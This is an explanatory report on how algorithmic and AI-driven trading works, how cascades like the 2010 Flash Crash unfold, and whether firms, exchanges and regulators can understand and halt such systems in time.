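# Whether human operators can understand and stop algorithmic trading systems during fast market cascades

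## How automated trading works and who can stop it

Algorithmic trading uses computer programs to buy and sell shares, bonds, currencies and other financial instruments. The programs set some or all of the terms of each order: whether and when to send it, its price and size, and how to manage it afterwards. They work much faster than people, and many respond to the same prices, so one program's sale can trigger another's. Sometimes these reactions form a fast cascade, a chain that moves prices sharply within seconds or minutes. The best-known case is the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 in the United States. Operators, the people with authority to stop or change automated trading, work at trading firms, exchanges and regulators. To intervene during a cascade, they need some understanding of what is happening and a way to halt it.

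European supervisors interpret algorithmic trading broadly. The European Securities and Markets Authority's (ESMA) non-binding *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) counts trading as algorithmic if a program sets any term of an order other than the venue it goes to. This applies even if a trader approves each order before it is sent, because the program still chose the price or the size. It does not apply if a program only points out an opportunity and a person then trades it by hand. ESMA adds that professional trading without algorithms is now the exception.

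### The path of one order

A fund manager might want to sell 500,000 shares of a company at around $50, but nobody is waiting to buy that many at that price. A stock's liquidity is how many shares a trader can sell at once without moving the price much, and for most stocks that is well below 500,000. So the manager or their broker gives the order to an execution algorithm, a program that splits a large order into many small ones. It feeds these into the market over time, according to a research review by staff of the SEC, the US securities regulator (2014).

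Traders call the original instruction the parent order and the pieces child orders. The parent order specifies the share, whether to buy or sell, the quantity, a start and end time, and perhaps a limit on price or volume. Each child order has its own price, venue and instructions on how long it stays open. In the data presented in *Trading Algorithms* (Beason and Wahal, 2020), 2.3 million parent orders generated 300 million child order submissions, or about 130 per parent order.

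A common design aims for the volume-weighted average price, which is the day's average price weighted by trade size. If the program forecasts that 8% of the day's trading will fall between 10:00 and 10:30, it tries to sell 8% of the order (40,000 shares) in that half hour, a few hundred at a time. If the forecast is wrong, the program sells too fast or too slowly, even though its code works as written.

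Before a child order reaches the market it has to pass the executing firm's pre-trade controls, automatic checks that block an order because of, say, its size or price. ESMA lists five that European rules require:

- a price collar, which rejects prices too far from a reference price
- a maximum value per order
- a maximum volume per order
- a limit on the number of messages sent
- a throttle on a strategy that keeps executing repeatedly

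Each needs a hard block, which the trader cannot override. ESMA also recommends soft blocks, which are set at lower thresholds and alert the trader, who can still confirm the order and proceed. It expects firms to apply the size limits to both parent and child orders. If someone types 5,000,000 instead of 500,000, a limit applied only to the child orders would miss the error, because each would still be for 400 shares.

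The child order then goes to a trading venue. In a staff report on the market events of January 2021, the SEC lists the possible destinations for an individual investor's order: an exchange, an alternative trading system, or a market maker dealing off the exchange. A fund's child orders can go to much the same places. On an exchange, the order is matched against the order book, the list of standing offers to buy and sell at stated prices on that venue. Suppose the best offers to buy are 300 shares at $50.00 and 500 at $49.99. An order to sell 400 shares at whatever price is available takes all 300 at $50.00 and 100 of those at $49.99, which leaves $49.99 as the best price for the next seller.

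The buyer of those first 300 shares may well be a market maker, a trader that continuously offers both to buy and to sell and earns the difference between its two prices. If it bids $50.00 and asks $50.02, it earns two cents on each share it can resell at its asking price. Until then, it holds 300 shares it didn't particularly want while somebody keeps selling. Its program can lower both prices, offer to buy fewer shares, or sell the 300 elsewhere. Each choice changes what other programs observe.

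Market makers of this sort are often high-frequency traders. The Congressional Research Service's *High-Frequency Trading* (2014) notes that the term has no precise legal definition; it usually means automated trading that holds positions briefly and competes on reaction times far below a second. The fund's execution algorithm is also automated, but SEC staff do not classify such programs as high-frequency trading. The distinction matters for anyone trying to intervene, because the fund's program works through an order with a known size and end time, while the market maker's runs until its owner turns it off.

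Between the fund manager's decision and the trade, no person has to do anything.

### Rules, models and agents

The simplest trading programs follow handwritten rules, such as selling a set amount if the price falls below a certain level. A person who reads the code can predict what such a program will do with any given input. Statistical and machine-learning models get their behaviour from data instead. They range from plain regressions, which can be written on one line, to neural networks, which contain no readable rules. An AI trading agent uses a learned model, often a large language model, to choose and place trades without approval of each step. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Finance* (Aldridge, An and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes classical algorithms, which execute a fixed strategy, from agents, which monitor the market and revise their strategy as conditions change,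 within goals that people set. The paper is a survey of research, however, and much of what it describes is design rather than market practice.

*AI in Trading* (2026), by the Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB), an industry body, is the fullest recent account of practice in wholesale markets. It is based on discussions with FMSB's members and describes systems that combine AI with conventional programs. Most commonly, an AI model forecasts price, volume or liquidity, and a conventional program does the trading. The volume forecast in the example above is a typical use. Some firms also let models choose the venue or split the parent order. In one of FMSB's illustrative cases, a currency dealer uses language models to turn news into signals, but keeps them several steps away from any order because they are too slow. Closer to the market, it uses reinforcement learning (training by trial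 and reward) to adjust its prices to clients. Independent limits on position, size and price still apply before a model's output can reach the market. In February 2026, FMSB knew of no generative AI in direct trading applications and no system running with full autonomy.

FMSB's members have an interest in the view that existing controls are enough, so independent evidence would help. Sarah Breeden (2026) of the Bank of England said in a June speech, *Agents of change*, that trading firms for now mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, and that this could change quickly. But her evidence for how firms use it now is FMSB's own review, so the speech doesn't independently support that claim.

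Retail customers can already trade through AI agents. The trading platform Moomoo opened to agents in April 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *The AI shift turning everyday investors into mini quant funds*. Its US chief executive guesses that agents could execute about 20% of its volume by the end of the year, though this is a vendor's forecast about one broker. In late September, Roberts (2026) reported in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* that Robinhood had launched agents for which customers choose between OpenAI and Anthropic models. This narrow choice is one reason to worry about herding, in which many traders act alike because they follow one another or respond in the same way to the same signal.

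In Interactive Brokers' older service, a connected AI drafts an order and the client reviews and submits it, so engineers would say the client is "in the loop." In October the broker announced a service in which the client moves money into a separate partition and gives instructions in ordinary language, and the AI submits orders without asking each time. The client is now "on the loop," which means supervising and able to step in. Some of the broker's sample instructions are rules that a programmer could have written decades ago, such as "Each morning, trim any position above 10% of my portfolio back to 8%." But a language model now interprets the instructions, and customers can write much vaguer ones.

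### What each operator can see and stop

The trading firm has the closest view, because it has the code and can see its own orders, positions and losses as they build up. The UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) covered ten firms that trade with their own money. It found that many kept a detailed inventory of their algorithms, listing each one's intended behaviour, owner, markets and approved operators. Many also ran their checks on an internal server, so that an order in breach could not leave the firm. However, some inventories did not name the approved operators, some compliance staff had a weak understanding of the controls, and some firms that used other companies' algorithms lacked a good technical understanding of how those had been developed.

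A firm can stop its trading with a kill switch, which cancels the open orders of one algorithm or of the whole firm and blocks new ones. Under the British version of RTS 6, a European technical standard, firms must keep a kill switch that withdraws unexecuted orders immediately, according to a summary by the law firm Charles Russell Speechlys. ESMA expects firms that rent algorithms to be able to suspend them without the supplier's consent. A firm cannot see inside anyone else's system and knows its competitors only through the prices and orders that appear in the market.

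An exchange sees every order on its own book, including orders that never trade, but it does not see the parent order. When 400 shares arrive for sale, its market supervisors cannot tell whether they are the last of the fund's holding or the first of 500,000. The exchange also may not see what the same firms are doing on other venues. Its tools are therefore blunt. A circuit breaker halts trading in an asset or a whole market when prices move past a set limit, and a price band prevents trades outside moving upper and lower limits. Cliff (2011), in *Regulatory scrutiny of algorithmic trading systems*, quotes a draft European directive with gentler measures, which would have required exchanges to slow the flow of orders when their systems neared capacity and to cap the ratio of unexecuted orders to trades.

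During a cascade, a regulator can easily see less of the market than an exchange does, though over a year it may see the most. The DESK's *SEC report on algo trading highlights lack of joint oversight*, written about a 2020 SEC staff report, observed that the exchange group CME then had a view across most US Treasury trading, in both bonds and futures, and that no regulator did. The FCA's review suggests that supervisors ordinarily work from yearly self-assessments, validation reports, answers to data requests, and meetings.

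Cliff questioned what firms should include in the annual description of their algorithmic strategies that the draft directive required, and what a regulator would do with it. He estimated that doing the job properly would cost at least a billion euros a year across the European Union. The FCA did get a list of weaknesses to fix from its documents. But a self-assessment describes how a firm intends to behave, and it doesn't show what an algorithm is doing at a given moment. During a cascade, a regulator therefore depends largely on firms and exchanges. Its main contribution comes earlier, through rules that require firms to have kill switches and exchanges to have controls.

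### Four questions for an operator

Interpretability is the degree to which a person can tell what a system is doing, why, and what it will do next. Whether a system is interpretable enough depends on what the person has to decide. For somebody deciding whether to intervene, it helps to take the matter as four separate questions:

1. **What is the system doing?** Which orders has it sent, how fast is it trading, and what does it now hold?
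2. **Why is it doing that?** An answer needs a faithful explanation, one that reports what actually produced the decision. A plausible story about it is not enough.
3. **What will it do next?** Will it slow down by itself, carry on, or speed up as the price falls?
4. **What will happen if I stop it?** What does the firm still hold afterwards, and what does the market lose?

A person may be able to answer one of these questions but not another. In the fund's sale, a risk officer at the broker gets an alert shortly after ten o'clock that the algorithm has sold 120,000 shares in ten minutes, when its usual pace would have been about 13,000. Her screen shows the orders, the fills and the 380,000 shares still to go, so she knows what the program is doing. She also finds that the volume forecast has jumped, but the forecast comes from a neural network with several hundred inputs, and nobody on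 the desk can tell which of them caused the jump. FMSB concedes that with advanced models it may not be possible to trace an output back to particular inputs, even though anyone can check afterwards whether the forecast was right.

To halt the program, she only needs to know what it is doing and what stopping it would do. If she stops it, the open child orders disappear, the fund keeps 380,000 shares for a while longer, and a trader can sell them by hand or wait until tomorrow. The fund may lose money if the price drops in the meantime, but she can estimate roughly how much. If she were inclined to wait and watch, she would also want to know what the program will do next. The reason for the jump becomes pressing when somebody asks her to switch the program back on.

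ESMA and FMSB differ on how important it is to explain an algorithm's decisions. ESMA reads the rules as requiring that algorithms be explainable and that firms be able to explain how AI affects their decisions. FMSB expects practical limits on explaining how complex models work internally, and would focus instead on monitoring outputs and on independent controls. FMSB's position looks stronger for an emergency halt, since the risk officer could act without an explanation. It is weaker for testing and approval, because there is time to investigate a model's reasoning, and a model that trades well for a bad reason may pass every check on its outputs until conditions change.

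Her case was also easy because stopping a fund from selling removes no offers to buy from the market. Suppose the alert had instead concerned the market maker, which buys shares and sells futures against them to cancel the risk. If the kill switch takes effect when only one of those trades is complete, the market maker is left exposed. Its standing offers to buy also disappear from the order book just as others are trying to sell. Its risk officer can read its positions on her screen as easily as her counterpart at the broker could, but the effect of stopping depends on how many other market makers are still trading, which her screen doesn't show.

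## How automated reactions turn one order into a market-wide fall

When a market maker's risk officer stops the firm's program, the order book has fewer offers to buy, and other firms' programs react. These reactions can cascade without a bug in any program. Each program can follow an instruction that makes sense for its owner, while its orders change the prices and volumes that other programs react to.

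### The reactions that spread a fall

An execution algorithm may sell a fixed share of the market's trading volume, for example 9% of the previous minute's. The owner wants to keep its sales small relative to the market, and takes heavy volume as a sign that there are plenty of buyers. But volume includes the algorithm's own trades and every resale of what it sold. If a market maker buys 100 contracts from the algorithm and sells them to a second market maker, who sells them to a third, the recorded volume is 300. The algorithm then sells faster, even though no long-term investor has bought any of the contracts.

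Market makers resell because they limit how much inventory they hold. When a market maker nears its limit and cannot attract buyers by lowering its prices, it sells to whoever is still bidding and then competes with the fund for the same buyers.

A trading program can also stop quoting. Many programs pause automatically when a price moves past a set threshold, so that a person can check what is happening. A pause removes the program's offers to buy, though it adds no sell orders. Suppose the best offers to buy a share are for 300 at $50.00 and 500 at $49.99, and the next is a large one at $49.80. If the firms behind the first two withdraw, the next order to sell 400 shares trades at $49.80, and the price has dropped by 20 cents without any increase in selling.

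Other sales come from stop-loss orders that investors placed long before, which are standing instructions to sell once the price falls to a chosen level, often at whatever price is then available. Margin selling is the forced sale of shares bought with borrowed money. Suppose an investor buys $100 of shares with $50 of borrowed money, and the broker requires the investor's own stake to stay above a quarter of the shares' value. Once the shares are worth less than $66.67, the broker sells unless the investor adds cash. In both cases a lower price leads to selling, which lowers the price again.

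A fall can also move between markets. A futures contract on a share index and a fund that holds the same shares should have nearly the same price. If the futures price drops first, traders called arbitrageurs buy the contract and sell the fund or the shares to earn the difference. This adds a buyer to the futures market and a seller to the share market, where other market makers have their own inventory limits and pause thresholds.

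### When a loop dies out and when it grows

Whether these reactions fade or build up depends on how much further selling each unit of selling provokes, which is called the loop's gain. The gain equals how far the price falls per unit sold, multiplied by how much other traders sell per unit of price decline.

If selling 1,000 contracts lowers the price by one point, and other programs together sell 500 contracts for each point it falls, then each round of selling leads to another half its size. This ratio, called the gain, is 0.5. A sale of 1,000 contracts leads to sales of 500, then 250, then 125, and the total approaches 2,000, which is the first sale divided by one minus the gain. If some market makers withdraw, selling 1,000 contracts might lower the price by 2.4 points instead. With the other programs still selling 500 contracts per point, the gain rises to 1.2, and each round of selling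 is larger than the one before.

| Round | Contracts sold, gain 0.5 | Contracts sold, gain 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 500 | 1,200 |
| 3 | 250 | 1,440 |
| 4 | 125 | 1,728 |
| 5 | 63 | 2,074 |
| Total after ten rounds | 1,998 | 25,959 |
| Price fall after ten rounds | 2 points | 62 points |

If each round takes one second, after three seconds the price has fallen by less than two points in the first market and almost nine in the second. The sellers' code is the same in both markets, so nobody could find the difference by reading it. The growth ends when the programs have nothing left to sell, when buyers decide the price is low enough to buy, or when somebody halts trading.

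The same arithmetic applies to a volume rule. An algorithm that sells 9% of recent volume has a gain of 0.09 multiplied by the number of times each contract changes hands. With three trades per contract, the gain is 0.27. The loop would grow on its own only if each contract changed hands more than eleven times within the minute. A volume rule therefore does most of its harm in combination with other reactions, especially when market makers are trading rapidly with one another.

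### 6 May 2010, minute by minute

The official account of the Flash Crash is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the US futures regulator (CFTC) and securities regulator (SEC). MarketWatch published an edited version of the report's summary as *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010). The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Each contract was worth $50 times the index, or roughly $55,000 that day, and traded only on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME).

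Investors were already worried about Greek government debt that day, and at about 1 p.m. New York time the euro began to fall sharply. By 2:30 the Dow Jones index was down about 2.5%. Standing offers to buy the E-mini had shrunk from nearly $6 billion in the early morning to $2.65 billion.

At 2:32 a mutual fund company, which the staff did not name but the press widely identified as Waddell & Reed, started to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. It wanted to protect shares it already owned against a fall. The order was about one and a half times as large as all the standing offers to buy. The company used an execution algorithm that aimed to sell at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume and ignored price and time. For an earlier sale of at least this size, the company had combined manual trading with several algorithms that considered price and time, and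 the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell. This time the whole order took about 20 minutes.

High-frequency traders, other intermediaries, longer-term investors and arbitrageurs bought the first batches. The high-frequency traders built up a combined holding of about 3,300 contracts. Between 2:41 and the end of 2:44 they sold some 2,000 of these, and the E-mini fell by about 3%. Over the same four minutes they bought and sold nearly 140,000 contracts, a third of all trading. As volume rose, the fund's algorithm sold faster. Arbitrageurs bought the E-mini and sold SPY, a fund that tracks the same index, and SPY also fell by about 3%.

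Then, with too few other buyers, the high-frequency traders began to trade mostly with one another, which the staff compared to passing a hot potato. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 they traded over 27,000 contracts, about half of all contracts traded, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Offers to buy the E-mini shrank to $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level. The price dropped another 1.7% in about 15 seconds, bringing its loss to more than 5% in four and a half minutes.

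At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the CME paused E-mini trading for five seconds. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, Journal of Finance, 2017) explains that the safeguard acts when a chain of stop orders would otherwise move the price beyond a preset range, six index points for the E-mini. During the pause, traders could enter, change and cancel orders, but the exchange executed none of them. It then restarted trading with an auction like the one that opens each day.

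The price stabilised when trading resumed at 2:45:33, and soon began to recover. The five-second pause was hardly long enough for a person to read an alert, let alone investigate it, but programs could cancel or replace their orders and new buyers could enter theirs. The timing suggests that the pause helped, but buyers might have come back without it at a price more than 5% lower, and a single event is not enough to tell whether they would have.

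### The second collapse, in single shares

While the futures recovered, many individual shares kept falling. In interviews, trading firms told the regulators' staff that their systems had paused automatically when prices moved past preset thresholds. The purpose of these pauses was to let traders and risk managers assess the market before trading resumed. According to the summary in MarketWatch, they had several things to check:

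- whether the price moves were real or came from faulty data
- how much the firm held and how much it had lost
- whether its systems could cope with the volume
- whether exchanges might later cancel some of its trades

Some also feared that a catastrophe had happened somewhere and that they had not yet heard of it.

These were sensible questions for each firm, but while people considered them, their programs were not offering to buy. Some firms resumed with a wider gap between their buying and selling prices, some offered to trade smaller amounts, and a significant number left the market. Others switched to manual trading but could follow only a few securities because volume had grown nearly tenfold. Dealers who normally fill retail customers' orders themselves sent most of those orders to the exchanges. Stop-loss orders added to the selling.

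In some shares, the only orders left were stub quotes, which are placeholders at absurd prices that market makers used to meet their obligation to quote continuously even when they did not want to trade. An order at any available price could therefore sell a share for a penny or buy one for $100,000. But more than 98% of the 2 billion shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 changed hands within 10% of their 2:40 price. By about 3:00, firms had checked their data and systems, buyers and sellers had returned, and most prices were back to normal.

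That evening the exchanges and FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, agreed to cancel every trade at least 60% away from the 2:40 price, which came to over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities. If a share was at $40 at 2:40, for example, sales at $16 or less were cancelled. Nobody knew this cut-off while the market was falling. A firm that bought at $15 and resold at $30 could have its purchase cancelled but not its sale, leaving it owing shares it didn't have. This risk gave traders a reason to stay away just when the market needed buyers. Many later complained to the staff about how the exchanges had chosen the cut-off.

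So, on 6 May, human review came at a price. It let firms check for errors before they risked more money, and it also lengthened the time for which their offers were missing. (Regulators introduced pauses for individual shares that summer, so that trading in a share would stop everywhere at once.)

### What the trade records show about intermediaries

Kirilenko and colleagues had records of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, including which accounts bought and sold. They used the three days before the crash to identify intermediaries, which were accounts that bought and sold throughout the day but held little at any one time. They called the 16 most active intermediaries High Frequency Traders and the rest, about 190 on an average day, Market Makers. They could then test whether the same accounts behaved differently on 6 May.

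Both groups kept their holdings within narrow limits. The High Frequency Traders' combined holding never went much above 4,000 contracts, and the Market Makers' never exceeded 1,500. Together they never held as many as 6,000 during the four days, even in the crash, when one seller had 75,000 to sell. They could delay a fall for a few minutes while somebody else decided to buy, but they couldn't absorb an order of that size. Other accounts absorbed most of the imbalance, and many of them were probably arbitrageurs who were selling shares at the same time.

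The authors then compared, second by second, how each group's holdings changed with the price. On normal days, High Frequency Traders tended to buy as the price rose and sell as it fell. Market Makers tended to do the opposite, as traditional theory predicts for dealers who buy at a discount from impatient sellers. Only the Market Makers' pattern changed when prices fell during the crash. Just before the pause, the High Frequency Traders sold about 2,000 contracts, while the Market Makers held what they had bought until after the pause.

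If her program was typical of the group, a risk officer at one of the 16 firms would have noticed little unusual in how it responded to price changes. Selling 2,000 contracts is routine when the market holds billions of dollars of offers to buy, but the same sale has a much greater effect when most of those offers have gone. She could not have detected that change in the market by checking whether her program was behaving as usual. This result describes the group as a whole, and some firms may have behaved quite differently, since the paper omits results for individual accounts for confidentiality.

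The study cannot establish what caused the crash. It notes that prices and holdings influence each other, and it draws no causal conclusion from the comparison. Kirilenko and colleagues went further in an earlier version, from 2014, claiming that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it by trading ahead of slower participants. The paper also does not independently confirm the official account, because the regulators' staff used its preliminary analysis in their description of the E-mini.

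### How much one seller mattered

The day after the staff published their findings, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) concluded in *Crash Cart* that "there was no one culprit," but he also described the markets as going into shock when the 75,000-contract sale began. People have argued ever since about how much of the fall that sale caused.

In a reply quoted by the finance blog Misunderstood Finance (2010), the CME, which ran the market, called its customer's orders legitimate hedging and pointed out that the 75,000 contracts were 1.3% of the day's volume and less than 9% of the volume during the sale. These figures are a weak defence. The algorithm aimed for 9% of volume, so its share would have been close to that whether the market was deep or nearly empty. Much of the volume in the worst seconds also came from high-frequency traders passing the same contracts around.

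Net selling is more informative because it excludes contracts that somebody bought and quickly resold. By the staff's count, longer-term sellers sold over 80,000 contracts net between 2:32 and 2:45, and longer-term buyers bought about 50,000. The fund's algorithm accounted for about 35,000 of the sales, more than the gap of 30,000 between selling and buying. But we can't work out what would have happened without the algorithm just by subtracting its sales, because other investors sold more than 45,000 contracts in those 13 minutes, and some of them may have been reacting to the fall that the algorithm helped to produce.

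The algorithm's selling after the pause is the strongest evidence against blaming the order alone. The algorithm had sold 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes before the low, enough to exhaust the intermediaries at 2:44. It then sold the other 40,000 or so in roughly six minutes, finishing by about 2:51. This was more than twice as fast, but the price was rising and the market absorbed the sales because buyers had returned.

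Nanex, a market data company, argued that the algorithm never sent orders priced to trade immediately, which would mean that it waited for buyers. Kirilenko and colleagues dispute this, citing a later study by Menkveld and Yueshen. The study found that half of the algorithm's sell orders were market orders, which trade at the best price available, and half were limit orders, which set a minimum price. This favours the official account on this point, although using limit orders for half of the orders was less reckless than the phrase "without regard to price" may suggest.

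### The spoofing case

In April 2015, almost five years after the crash, US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a futures trader in London, with spoofing, which means placing orders he intended to cancel in order to mislead others about how much selling or buying interest there was. The CFTC (2015) alleged that Sarao used a program that typically placed four to six exceptionally large sell orders at once, at consecutive price levels. Programs that read the order book could treat these orders as a sign that the price would fall, and lower or withdraw their own offers to buy.

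According to the criminal complaint, reproduced in BrokeAndBroker's *FULL TEXT Criminal Complaint in USA v. Sarao Flash Crash Case*, Sarao's program ran from 11:17 to 1:40 on 6 May. During that time his orders made up 20% to 29% of all offers to sell the E-mini. He also placed 135 large sell orders by hand and cancelled 132 of them. The complaint's times are probably Chicago time, because a CFTC (2015) release says the program ran for over two hours, until immediately before the steep drop. If so, it stopped at 2:40 in New York, a minute before the worst of the fall began.

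Sarao pleaded guilty in November 2016 to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud. In its settlement of the civil case, the CFTC (2016) found that he had "contributed to" an extreme imbalance in the order book. The agency's expert, the economist Terence Hendershott, had used similar words in a declaration quoted in FindKnowDo's *CFTC Publishes Appendix to Motion against Nav Sarao*. Neither statement means that the crash would not have happened without him.

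The main objection is that he spoofed regularly. The complaint lists at least 12 days as examples, including 4, 5 and 10 May 2010, and only one was the day of the Flash Crash. FindKnowDo's *CFTC Proposes Consent Order to Resolve Price Manipulation and Spoofing Case* concludes from this that his orders did not cause the crash. The pattern does show that his spoofing was not enough on its own to crash the market, but it does not rule out a contribution. On 6 May the order book was already thin and a very large seller was about to arrive, and a push that is harmless on an ordinary day can matter when the loop's gain is close to one. The evidence is consistent with his spoofing having contributed, but it gives no good way to measure how much.

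The 2010 investigators could have looked into this much earlier. James Moser, who was then the CFTC's acting chief economist and oversaw its report, later said in Treasury & Risk's *Trading Abuses Go Unpunished* (2015) that they had the entire order book from the CME but did not look for spoofing because they weren't thinking about it. The trade records that Kirilenko and colleagues used could not have revealed spoofing, because they contain only executed orders and a spoofer tries not to execute.

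### 15 October 2014 and the time it takes to explain

Four years later, something similar happened in the market for US government bonds, but prices rose instead of falling. In the twelve minutes from 9:33 a.m. on 15 October 2014, buyers drove up the price of Treasury bonds and it then fell back, with no major announcement to explain it. A bond's yield falls when its price rises. According to the law firm Proskauer, the yield on the ten-year bond moved within a range of 0.37 percentage points that day but finished only 0.06 points below where it opened. Treasury & Risk's *Banks Called Out for Treasuries Volatility* (2015) reported that the market had made larger moves within a day only three times since 1998, each time after a significant policy announcement.

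Some of the mechanics were familiar. For about six minutes, banks offered almost nothing for sale, while high-frequency trading firms were often on both sides of the same trade, as Treasury & Risk also reported. Such trades add to volume without changing who owns the bonds. But investigators found no order comparable to the 75,000-contract one.

The US Treasury, the Federal Reserve Board, the New York Fed, the SEC and the CFTC examined the event together. They had non-public data from both the bond and futures markets, according to the Treasury. Their report, published almost nine months later on 13 July 2015, found "no single cause for the abrupt moves," according to the New York Fed's *Oct 15 Joint Staff Report Overview*, but listed conditions that probably contributed. The Center for Financial Stability's *Regulators Issue Joint Staff Report on Volatility in Treasury Markets* names three: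 changes in investors' positions and in their views of global risk, a thinner order book, and changes in who was trading and offering to trade. These conditions help explain why the market was fragile that morning, but not why it moved at 9:33 in particular.

There may have been no unusual trigger, because an ordinary order can start a cascade if the feedback gain is already above one. Or the investigators may have missed an unusual trigger, as they missed Sarao in 2010.

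Even the Flash Crash, which had an obvious large seller, took months to explain. Staff released preliminary findings on 18 May 2010 and their main findings on 30 September, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. Compliance Week reported that after twelve days of work, the preliminary report ran to 151 pages and still had six working hypotheses. Staff had found no evidence of a typing error, hacking or terrorism, any of which an operator might reasonably have suspected on the afternoon of the crash.

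The steepest part of the fall lasted four and a half minutes. The CME's safeguard was triggered by a price limit, so it could act without anyone knowing what had caused the crash. The traders who returned to the share market by 3:00 didn't know the cause either. They resumed trading after checking that their data were sound and their systems worked, nearly five months before regulators told them about the 75,000 contracts.

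## How much time a cascade leaves a person

The steep decline on 6 May 2010 lasted four and a half minutes, which was long enough for a person to read a screen and make a phone call. But many automated trades take less time than a person needs to see a light come on, and some human decisions take much longer than four and a half minutes.

### Races measured in microseconds

Some of the best measurements of trading speed come from races between firms to exploit an out-of-date price. Suppose a market maker in London is offering a share at £10.00 when a price change in a related market makes it worth £10.02. Other firms' programs try to buy at £10.00 before the market maker's program can cancel the offer. All the programs receive the same information, so the fastest one wins.

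Ordinary market records leave out attempts to trade or cancel that arrive too late, because those attempts don't change the order book. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, used the messages between firms and the London Stock Exchange, which include the failed attempts. Their data covered the FTSE 350, an index of large British companies, in autumn 2015. The sample contained 2.2 billion messages over 43 trading days, according to a National Bureau of Economic Research summary, *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*.

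They counted a race when at least two participants went for the same share at the same price, at least one succeeded and at least one failed. The messages also had to arrive too close together for the second participant to be responding to the first. The exchange typically took about 150 microseconds (millionths of a second) to process a message and report the result, and the fastest response to such a report took another 29. The messages therefore usually had to arrive within about 180 microseconds of each other, and they capped this window at 500.

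The average FTSE 100 share had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The first winner beat the first loser by 79 microseconds on average, though the most common margin was only 5 to 10 microseconds. A share's races took up 0.043 seconds of the day in total but accounted for about 22% of trading volume. In about 4% of races, the loser's message had reached the exchange first, but random delays inside the exchange's systems reversed the order.

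These durations depend partly on the definition of a race, which caps the gap at 500 microseconds. When Aquilina and colleagues allowed up to three milliseconds (thousandths of a second), races made up 44% of FTSE 100 volume, though some of the later orders may have been responses to the earlier ones. The data also come from one exchange eleven years ago. The durations measure the gap between winner and loser, not how long either took to react. Two programs could each take a millisecond to respond to the news and still finish 10 microseconds apart.

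The 180-microsecond window is more informative about cascades than the races themselves. A chain reaction needs one program to respond to the result of another's order, and the fastest firms took roughly 180 microseconds to do that. At that pace, a thousand reactions could follow one another in less than a fifth of a second. Few real chains would be that fast at every step, but the figure gives an idea of what is technically possible.

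### Price spikes that end within a second and a half

A race over a stale price usually moves the market very little. In *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012; later version in *Scientific Reports*, 2013), Johnson, Zhao and colleagues looked for larger movements in share prices between 2006 and 2011. They counted a spike when a price moved in the same direction at least ten times in a row, by more than 0.8% in total, in less than 1.5 seconds. A $50 share, for example, would have to drop below $49.60. They found 18,520 spikes, up or down, or roughly a dozen per trading day across the market.

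The sizes of spikes lasting more than a second followed a regular statistical pattern, a power law, but the pattern broke down as Johnson and colleagues included shorter ones. For falls, the change was complete at about 650 milliseconds, roughly the time a chess grandmaster needs to realise that her king is in checkmate. They concluded that below this limit people no longer take part and programs trade only with one another. In their model, very fast programs have to be simple, so they have few strategies to choose from. Many of them then pick the same one at once and push the price in the same direction.

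The match with human reaction times is suggestive, but the data do not identify who traded, and other researchers have found simpler explanations for many spikes. In *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, Golub, Keane and Poon (2012) studied 5,140 spikes from four volatile months, which lasted 413 milliseconds on average. They attributed 68% to intermarket sweep orders, which US rules allow traders to use for speed. A trader who sends one must take the best price on every other exchange at the same time, but can then work through the remaining offers on a single exchange even if there are better ones elsewhere. On 7 October 2008, Goldman Sachs shares fell by $1.89, or 1.6%, in under 400 milliseconds and immediately recovered. Of the 58 trades, 57 were marked as sweep orders.

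Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2017), in *Impact and Recovery Process of Mini Flash Crashes*, examined 5,529 spikes from 2007 and 2008. In 57% of the falls and 60% of the rises, a single large order moved the best available price by at least half a percent. A person could have placed such an order, so they concluded that high-frequency trading was not the main cause of most spikes. In the published abstract, they softened this to "not necessarily due to feedbacks in High Frequency Trading." One weakness was that their records gave times only to the nearest second, so they had to space the trades evenly within each second.

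*Ultrafast Extreme Events* (Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr, 2025), which shares an author with the earlier study, found a similar result using much finer timestamps. Among 100 heavily traded US shares in each year, there were 526 spikes in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. Of the 2021 spikes, 444 happened in American Airlines shares on a single day, when traders who had bet against shares were rushing to buy them back. Without these, the number still nearly doubled.

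The largest jumps tended to occur on small volumes, and the spread between buying and selling prices widened beforehand. Henrichs and colleagues take this as evidence that thin liquidity, rather than chains of reactions, causes most spikes. Their evidence for thin liquidity is good, but it does not exclude reactions. They suspect that cancelled orders created the gaps in the order book, and programs may have cancelled those orders because the price had moved, which would also be a reaction. They lacked the full order-book data that might show why traders cancelled.

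The right remedy depends on the cause. An automatic pause can interrupt a chain of small orders, but if a single oversized order empties the book, only a pre-trade control could have prevented the spike. A person cannot do anything within 413 milliseconds in either case. The price also does not always correct itself. A quarter of the spikes that Braun and colleagues studied had almost disappeared after one further trade, but in about 30%, the price had reversed less than a fifth of the move dozens of trades later.

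### What each delay costs

An operator has to notice that something is wrong, work out what it is, decide what to do, get permission if she needs it, and act. Laboratory measurements mostly concern the first and last of these steps. *Flying by the seat of their pants* (Baxter and Cartlidge, 2013) reports that a person takes about 150 to 200 milliseconds to respond to a simple light or sound. According to Johnson and colleagues, the fastest a person can notice a cue and physically react to it is about one second in many areas of life.

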